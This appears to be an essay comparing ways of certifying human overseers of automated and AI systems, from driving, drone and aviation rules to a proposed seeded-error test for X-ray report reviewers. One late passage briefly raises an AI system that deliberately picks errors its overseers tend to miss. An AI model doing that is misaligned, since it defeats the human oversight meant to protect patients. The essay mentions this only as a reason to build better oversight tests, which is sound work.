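California's 2026 rules set licensing qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers, according to Today's Trucking's *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that these provisions also cover remote assistants. Under the earlier text of the California Code of Regulations, the manufacturer that needed the remote operators also ran their training programme and certified that each had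 completed enough training to work safely.

The best-known numbers in the rules are used to qualify vehicles, not the people who oversee them. A manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, before moving to the next phase. The first phase has a safety driver in the vehicle and the second does not. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours. A company could meet that threshold by dividing the hours equally among 100 safety drivers, who would each get 20 hours of experience, or among five, who would each get 400.

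California has also narrowed what manufacturers report about takeovers by test drivers. They used to report every time someone switched off the automated driving, even as a precaution. Now they report a takeover only if it responded to a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. The DMV concluded that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine decisions.

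That is a good reason if the aim is to judge the vehicle. The old reports were of little use for judging drivers either, because nobody could tell from them which interventions were necessary or how many dangers the driver missed. But a regulator that wanted to assess drivers would have to ask manufacturers separately for information on cautious takeovers as well as necessary ones, because a driver who takes over constantly will catch every failure.

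One California rule measures performance more directly by requiring companies to respond to calls from police and other emergency services within 30 seconds. It applies to the company, so an individual remote worker could be slow as long as somebody else answered. It also measures only how quickly the company responds, not whether the answer is right.

### Driving experience, degrees and drones

China comes closer to counting experience. Its 2021 national road-test rules require test drivers to have at least three years' driving experience and no record of serious traffic offences. The company that runs the test must also train them to handle emergencies.

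Three years is a modest minimum, and it probably excludes some beginners who would drive badly after taking over from the automated system. But it counts time as a driver, and someone could drive every day for three years without ever supervising an automated system. If a company can establish the three years from the date on a licence, it may not know how much the person drove.

Germany emphasises technical knowledge. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can approve a vehicle's manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle from a distance. The regulation that followed in 2022 requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. An engineer may well understand a fault message better than an experienced driver would, but it is much less certain that the engineer would also judge traffic better.

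In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight in the United States. A company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for its flights as a whole, and flight coordinators to oversee particular flights and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate, and the company would be responsible for training the people it appointed.

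This contrasts sharply with the FAA's rules for airline pilots. It makes sense if the drone flies itself and the coordinator's main task is to send it home. The non-pilots in Martos and Duerksen's simulator managed that sort of flight well, although their automation made no mistakes for them to catch.

The table compares the main requirements for each role. The AI Act's requirements are not yet in force, AESIA's are advisory, and those for the US drone role come from the FAA's 2025 proposal.

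| Role | What is counted | What is tested | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer of a high-risk AI system, EU | No minimum time | No set test | The deployer |
| Reviewer of remote biometric matches, EU | Two people for each match | No set test | The deployer |
| Overseer under AESIA's guide, Spain | No minimum time | Learning after training; response to forced errors | The deployer |
| Remote driver or assistant, California | Completion of training | Whatever the required licence covers | The state sets the requirements; under the earlier text, the manufacturer certified the training |
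| Test driver, China | Three years' driving experience | Driving, through the licence | The government sets the minimum; the company trains |
| Technical supervisor, Germany | A technical qualification | Technical knowledge, through the qualification | The government sets the qualification |
| Flight coordinator for drones, US | Completion of training | No pilot's test | The company |

### The premises behind each approach

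An employer free to choose its overseers, as under Article 26, may rely on nearly all of the argument for hours without noticing. If a hospital appoints Anna because she has read X-rays the longest, it assumes premises 1 to 4: that she spent those years on the task, that they made her competent, that her competence has lasted, and that it is the kind an overseer needs. The hospital avoids premise 5 only because it compares candidates instead of applying a threshold. If it appoints Carla after watching her find the tool's errors, it hardly needs the argument.

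Training requirements such as California's replace experience with instruction, but they depend on similar assumptions. A certificate of completion shows that someone took a course, but the authority still has to assume that the person learned from it (premise 2) and will remember it when something goes wrong (premise 3). Premise 4 is easier to defend when the course covers the particular system, including how it fails, than when it is a general introduction to AI.

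China's three-year minimum relies most heavily on premise 4, because it works only if ordinary driving prepares a person to supervise a self-driving vehicle. It also relies on premise 5, although a low threshold meant to exclude beginners is easier to justify than a high one. Germany's requirement does not count time, but it relies on a different version of premise 4, that an engineer's knowledge carries over to decisions about traffic.

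These approaches do little to address premise 3. US rules for reactor operators require a minimum number of shifts each quarter and a test every year, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require recent practice. Under those two articles alone, a deployer could appoint a competent overseer in 2028 and never test that person again.

AESIA's forced errors largely remove the need for premises 1 and 2, because the deployer can see what the overseer does without knowing how they learned it. Premise 4 becomes a question of whether the forced errors resemble the ones the system really makes. Skill can still fade after the test, and an update can change the system's mistakes, so AESIA advises deployers to pay special attention to training and evaluation whenever there is a new version of the model or its data.

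## Certifying people by testing what they can do

Competency-based certification qualifies people by demonstrated performance instead of time served. Airlines have used it alongside hour requirements since 1990.

### Training to a standard at US airlines

US rules traditionally prescribed how many hours of training an airline pilot had to receive. In 1990 the FAA wrote that these programmed hours were "not conducive to the most efficient use of new training methods" and created a voluntary alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program. Under the agency's current guidance, *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), an airline breaks each crew member's job into tasks and writes a standard for each. Pilots then train until they meet the standards.

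The main test is a simulated flight in which technical faults and teamwork problems arise together. The FAA reasons that most accidents result from a chain of errors, which testing manoeuvres separately cannot reproduce. A crew that crashes the simulator fails, even if it performed well until then.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005) adds two features that would also suit overseers. In the first, known as First Look, examiners assess pilots returning for refresher training on some tasks before any briefing or practice, to find out which skills have faded since the last session. Airlines may also check captains on real flights without warning, and those that do must check each captain this way at least once every 24 months. Captains cannot prepare for a check they do not expect, so the result should be closer to how they normally fly.

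The programme replaced fixed hours of training but did not change the experience requirement. Applicants for a licence must still be "otherwise eligible" under the general rules, so a new first officer needs 1,500 hours or one of the reduced totals. An airline must also publish planned hours, which are an estimate of how long a typical student needs, and it must provide supervised flying and set requirements for recent practice.

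Each airline must convince the FAA that its programme is at least as safe as the rules it replaces. This argument concerns the airline's own training and does not compare its pilots with pilots who trained the old way. The records may not allow such a comparison. In 2018 Smith and colleagues found that none of the five regional airlines they visited kept numerical test scores. The airlines recorded only whether pilots finished each stage and whether they needed extra sessions. These records therefore don't distinguish a pilot who barely passed from one who passed easily, which is also a weakness of a 1,500-hour total.

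### The multi-crew pilot licence

ICAO went further in 2006 with the multi-crew pilot licence, which takes beginners straight to the co-pilot's seat of an airliner. An airline selects and sponsors the students, and instructors assess them throughout the course. Baldwin (2013) reports in *Pilot Project* that one training company required each student to pass 37 "testing gates". Courses averaged 284 hours of flying training, with 185 in simulators and only about 99 in real aircraft.

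*Bright Prospects* (Rosenkrans, 2014) describes ICAO's first analysis of the results, which covered 586 trainees. One training organisation had a 98% pass rate, and the rest had 100%. These figures overstate the training's success because ICAO did not count the students who dropped out. If 20 of 100 students leave and the remaining 80 pass, the pass rate is still 100%. Mitchell Fox, the ICAO official who presented the analysis, credited much of the success to the airlines' careful selection of students. The same training might work less well for a broader group.

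The figures on practice are more useful. Most programmes planned 12 take-offs and landings in the real airliner, but students needed about 14 on average, and in one case 36. After joining an airline, graduates flew an average of 105 supervised flights before they fully qualified, with a range of about 70 to 281. If airlines had released everyone after 105 flights, some graduates would have started too early and others would have stayed under supervision longer than they needed. Part of the range may reflect differences between airlines' standards, but a fourfold difference still casts doubt on premise 5, which assumes that one threshold can suit everybody.

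ICAO was surprised that some graduates had trouble monitoring the progress of a flight in cruise, the quietest part of the job and the part most like overseeing an AI system. A course built around demonstrated skill can evidently still neglect monitoring.

More recent evidence is encouraging. Balkan, Soran and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL*, compared 15 months of flight data from 123 multi-crew graduates and 251 traditionally trained first officers at one airline. The multi-crew graduates had significantly fewer hard landings and fewer touchdowns too far along the runway. The study compared about two dozen measures, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result for long touchdowns (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a correction for this, but the result for hard landings (p = 0.008) would not.

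The study is evidence against the fear that people who learn mostly in simulators will handle a real aircraft badly. It does not show that hours are unnecessary, because the two routes require similar amounts of training, with minimums of 240 and 250 hours in slides published by ICAO. The study therefore compares two kinds of training rather than different numbers of hours. The airline may also have selected the two groups differently.

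Even this licence requires at least 240 hours. Fox acknowledged that fixed hours were out of place in a competence-based scheme, and called them a temporary concession needed to reach agreement.

### Evidence-based training in Europe

European airlines can apply a similar approach to licensed pilots. In evidence-based training, analysts study accidents, flight data and training records to find out what pilots most need to practise. EASA's *EBT programme assessment and training topics* (2021), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires separate lists of topics for different generations of aircraft. Pilots attend at least two sessions a year, more than three months apart, and cover the full list over three years. Under the British version of the rule, UK CAA's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*, a pilot completes a session only after showing acceptable performance in every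 competency that the instructor observed.

The UK CAA's *ARO.OPS.226 Approval and oversight of evidence-based training programmes* requires an airline to explain in advance how the new programme can be as safe as its existing one. As in the United States, this is an assessment of a plan, not evidence of fewer accidents.

Europe also still uses hours, particularly for pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft. Under EASA's guidance, pilots should normally have three months and 150 hours on one type before they start training on another. After their first check on the new type, they should fly only that type for 50 hours or 20 flights. These hours have a narrower purpose than a career total. They keep a pilot from mixing up two aircraft while the habits for one are still new, which an examiner would struggle to test for in a single session.

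### Testing an overseer with planted errors

An operator who may have to take over needs a simulator test like the ones airlines use. For an overseer whose job is to catch wrong output, seeded errors are a closer match. Suppose a hospital wants to certify people to review an AI system's draft reports on wrist X-rays. It could build a test in five steps:

1. Name the error class, such as drafts that report no fracture when there is one.
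2. Collect 100 drafts that contain this error and 100 that correctly report no fracture.
3. Have specialists adjudicate every case, which means settling the right answer independently, with the help of later scans or the patient's recovery.
4. Mix the cases, ask the reviewer to approve or reject each draft, and record both the errors they catch and the correct drafts they wrongly reject.
5. Repeat the test with new cases and no drafts, so that the reviewer has to read the scans alone.

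Test cases that are meant to be problem-free need adjudication too. If a supposedly normal scan contains a fracture that the specialists missed, a reviewer who spots it will be marked down for a false alarm.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate combine into the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Someone who rejects drafts at random rejects bad and good ones at the same rate, so their d′ is 0 whether they reject a tenth of the drafts or nearly all of them.

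### Two reviewers with 2,000 hours each

Suppose Dana and Erik have each logged 2,000 hours of reviewing, and both take the test with the drafts.

| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Logged hours | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 90% | 75% |
| Correct drafts wrongly rejected | 30% | 5% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.32 |

The log does not distinguish Dana from Erik. Dana catches more errors mainly because she rejects far more drafts, so the detection rate alone overstates her ability relative to his. If their abilities stayed the same, the formula predicts that Dana would catch only about 56% of the errors if she rejected correct drafts as rarely as Erik does, and that Erik would catch about 96% if he rejected them as often as Dana does.

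The difference is large in ordinary work. If 1% of 10,000 drafts were wrong, Dana would catch 90 of the 100 errors and reject 2,970 correct drafts. Erik would catch 75 errors and reject 495 correct drafts. Dana's colleagues would have to recheck 33 correct drafts for each error she found, compared with between six and seven for Erik.

A high d′ does not by itself show who should get the job. If a missed fracture is very harmful and rechecking takes little work, the hospital may prefer Dana as she works now. Erik could probably do better than her if he learned to reject more drafts, but the hospital would have to test him again to be sure. An authority should therefore set a standard for both rates and use d′ to see whether a candidate falls short because of weak judgement or a badly placed cut-off.

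The same formula gives a pass mark. To catch 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, a reviewer needs a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. Neither Dana nor Erik is close to that, despite a year's full-time experience.

### How many cases a test needs

A score from one test is an estimate. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 bad and 100 good cases give d′ a standard error (the typical amount by which an estimate misses the true value) of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half the errors with 5% false alarms. By the same method, the standard error is 0.22 for Dana's score and 0.25 for Erik's, so it is about 0.33 for the difference between them. Their scores differ by 0.51, about one and a half standard errors. If they were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in eight.

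So the test that exposed the log's weakness could not reliably rank Dana and Erik either. With 400 cases of each kind, the gap would be about three standard errors, which is much more convincing. Adding only good cases also helps and requires fewer extra cases, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate when false alarms are rare. Gan and Gan find that using 400 good cases with the original 100 bad ones reduces the standard error from 0.25 to 0.16.

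Small tests are especially poor at detecting gradual decline. Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′, which in their illustration falls by 0.37 between tests, while the test's standard error is 0.8. An authority that retests one person each year could easily miss several years of decline. It would need longer tests, more time between tests, or results pooled from many people.

### Comparing scores with and without the AI

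The hospital needs both scores to know what to fix. A reviewer who reads scans badly without a draft probably lacks the underlying skill, so more practice at reading them might help. One who reads scans well without a draft but approves wrong drafts has a different problem, probably automation bias.

In the wrist test, d′ could hide automation bias. Every draft reports no fracture, so a reviewer who trusts the drafts too much will reject fewer bad ones and fewer good ones, and the two changes may cancel out in d′. The hospital would notice the problem only by looking at the detection rate.

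When the AI gives each case a graded score, such as the probability of an error, Gan and Gan's method can also predict how well reviewers should perform with the AI. In their additive model, reviewers with an unaided d′ of 1.645 and an AI with a d′ of 2.5 should reach a combined d′ of √(1.645² + 2.5²), or about 2.99, which means catching 91% of errors with 5% false alarms. If the reviewers reach only 2.6 with the AI, they catch 83% at the same false-alarm rate. They may be deferring to the AI when they should not, or they and the AI may rely on the same clues, so that a second look adds less than expected.

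Scoring the AI alone also shows when it has become worse without anyone noticing. These scores are also necessary if the goal is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone.

### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might ask whether an overseer has been warned about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor can answer both questions in minutes, but an overseer who passes could still approve every wrong output. A minimum number of experience hours is another checklist item with the same weakness.

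Empirical tests show whether oversight works, but they need experts to design them and interpret the results, which may not apply in other settings. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding a test where the checklist gives no clear answer. That is sensible for low-risk uses. But a completed checklist does not clearly show whether an overseer would catch an error, so a test should normally be required where a missed error could kill someone.

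Preparing and taking the test would require a manageable amount of time. If three specialists each spent five minutes on each of 200 cases, adjudication would take 50 hours in total, and the hospital could reuse the cases until candidates began to recognise them. At 30 cases an hour, a reviewer would need less than seven hours for one version of the test and just over 13 for both. That is much less time than 2,000 hours of reviewing, although the specialists' time costs more than logging hours.

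### Whether a test score holds up at work

People who know they are being tested usually try harder. A reviewer who expects half the drafts to be wrong will also look more closely than one who expects one in a thousand. Unannounced checks reduce the first problem, and planting errors among ordinary cases reduces both. Airport baggage screening does this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn after responding that the weapon was not real.

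Suppose a reviewer handles 240 drafts a day and the hospital plants errors in 1% of them. Collecting 100 responses to planted errors would take about 42 working days, so the score would cover good days and bad ones. If 0.5% of drafts were already wrong, the planted errors would triple the total, which might make reviewers more alert, distorting the measurement but helping patients. Reviewers would also hear promptly about planted errors they missed, feedback that ordinary oversight seldom allows. AESIA's advice to keep planted errors in a test environment is wiser unless the software reliably removes each one before anyone can act on it.

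A harder problem is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. Someone who writes a false report may leave clues that the AI would not, and reviewers could learn to recognise the writer's style. The best source of test errors is the AI system's own past mistakes, found by audit and kept out of training material. Even then, as Gan and Gan point out, the score covers only the types of error in the test. Dana may be excellent at spotting missed fractures but rarely notice when a report belongs to another patient.

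This limitation becomes serious if an AI system might choose errors that its overseers tend to miss. Gan and Gan note that researchers who test safeguards against deliberate sabotage by AI already produce simulated attacks, and these could serve as seeded errors. But a real attack could fall outside the class of errors tested, so a good score would not guarantee that the overseer would catch it.

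An update to the AI system can immediately make a test out of date. A new version may stop missing fractures and start reporting fractures that aren't there. Erik's score would then measure his ability to catch mistakes the system no longer makes. The hospital would need to collect errors from the new version and give its reviewers at least a short retest before relying on them. Logged hours can also become out of date after an update, but a retest can at least show whether a reviewer's skill still applies.

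Disagreement between assessors is a bigger problem for simulator tests than for tests with seeded errors, where software can count rejected drafts without an examiner's opinion. The Australian simulator checks showed that an examiner's marks may depend partly on a pilot's rank. EASA tries to limit such differences by requiring instructors in evidence-based training to practise consistent marking every year and to have their own competence assessed every three years. In the X-ray test, the specialists who adjudicate may disagree about whether a faint line is a fracture. It would be better for the hospital to score such cases separately and accept either answer where the specialists cannot agree, because leaving them out would make the test easier than the job.

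Finally, a score from a single day's test depends partly on luck. Suppose the pass mark is a d′ of 2.0, and Dana's and Erik's true abilities match their earlier scores. On a test with 100 bad and 100 good cases, Dana, who should fail, would have about an 18% chance of passing, rising to 33% if she could retake the test once. Erik, who should pass, would fail about 10% of the time.

Averaging two tests works much better than allowing a retake. It would reduce Dana's chance of passing to about 10% and raise Erik's to 96%. Two tests on different days would also catch some of the effects of tiredness or nerves, but neither would show how a reviewer performs in the seventh hour of a quiet shift unless the hospital held one then.

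### Combining supervision, practice and tests

Gan and Gan suggest that employers of overseers could borrow three elements from the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on a number of hours. Adding a supervised period at the start would make this a complete scheme for certifying newcomers.

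For the X-ray reviewers, it might look like this. The numbers are only illustrations, and the hospital would have to adjust them once it had results.

| Stage | Requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 500 drafts across day, night and weekend shifts, each also checked by a specialist | Varied cases, quick feedback and evidence from whole shifts |
| Entry test | 200 adjudicated cases with the AI's drafts and 200 without | Separate measures of skill and automation bias |
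| Continuing practice | 20 scans a week read before opening the draft | Regular use of unaided skill |
| Checks at work | Planted errors at unannounced times | Evidence of ordinary attention |
| Retest | Every year and after a major update to the AI | A chance to find faded skill or unfamiliar errors |
| Supervised return | Extra supervision after a failed test or too little practice | Correction before the person works alone again |

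Each part makes up for a weakness in another. The entry test can correct for a supervisor who likes a trainee too much to judge them fairly. The entry test is short, but the supervised shifts and the planted errors cover many ordinary days. A reviewer who completes the weekly scans carelessly will meet the practice requirement, but should do badly on the retest.

Some supporters of competency-based training still want experience to count. Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* reports that the Foundation, an independent safety organisation, wanted regulators to consider the quality of a pilot's hours as well as the quantity. EASA also uses "mixed" schemes, which combine competency-based training with a minimum course length and a skill test (Arnoldi, 2023, *EASA Regulatory Update*).

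Requiring hours of experience before the entry test could make a pass more trustworthy. Suppose a test passes 90% of fit candidates and 18% of unfit ones, roughly as in the example of Dana and Erik. If only 20% of candidates are fit, about 56% of those who pass will be fit. If a period of supervised work raises the share of fit candidates to 60%, about 88% of those who pass the same test will be fit. This is a good argument for requiring some experience before a test, provided that the experience improves candidates or leads weak ones to leave, rather than merely delaying everyone.

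Hours also help an employer manage training. If most trainees reach the standard after about 60 hours and one has not reached it after 180, the employer has reason to change the teaching or reconsider whether the job suits that trainee. The planned hours in the US airline programme can serve this purpose without counting as a qualification.

Experience matters most when an AI system is too new for anyone to have collected a good range of its mistakes. EASA does not allow evidence-based training for the first generation of jets, partly because too few still fly to support a list of training topics. Until a new system's first overseers have found enough errors to build a test, a long supervised period with every output checked may be the best available safeguard.
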